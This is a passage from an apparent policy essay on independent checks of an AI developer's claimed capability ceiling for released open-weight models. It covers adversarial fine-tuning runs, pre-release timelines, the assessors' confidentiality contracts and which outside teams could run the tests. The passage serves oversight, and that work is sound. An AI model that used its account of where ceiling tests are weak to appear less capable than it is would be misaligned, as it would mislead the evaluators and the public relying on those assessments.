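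Time before a release is tighter, though for smaller models training isn't the slowest step. OpenAI allowed 14 business days, or nearly three weeks, for changes to its gpt-oss tests, which would have been enough for about nine consecutive runs like OpenThoughts-Agent's. Building the environments, the reward program and the training data takes longer, so a second team needs to start on those well before the final weights exist, perhaps practicing on an earlier model.

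Outsiders can't copy OpenAI's private training system, so an exact rerun has to happen inside the company. Outsiders can make a fresh attempt without that system, but they may then be weaker than the attacker they are meant to represent.

Sample contract terms that OpenAI has published require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research, and treat the assessors' own work product as confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after going through it. Still, an assessor under these terms who refuted the company's ceiling claim shortly before a launch would need its permission to publish the result. A team that downloads public weights after the release doesn't need a confidentiality agreement.

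A practical compromise is for an outside team to design the training run and carry it out on the developer's cluster, so the dangerous weights never leave it. The outside team would choose the training data, reward and settings without seeing the developer's. This would deal with the compute and secrecy problems and most of the infrastructure problem that OpenAI describes, but both teams would share the same training software, including any bugs.

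Several kinds of organisation could form that second team. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already work with OpenAI and are better placed than most to handle dangerous results. Independent assessors know the tests, but they may need to hire people to train models, which takes different skills from testing finished ones. University groups can manage training runs the size of OpenThoughts-Agent's.

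Rival developers have the most suitable infrastructure and a motive to show that a competitor's model is more dangerous than its maker claims. That motive is useful when testing a capability ceiling because it drives them to try hard, and a neutral party can rescore their checkpoint to check a high score. If a rival reported a low score, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had tried hard.
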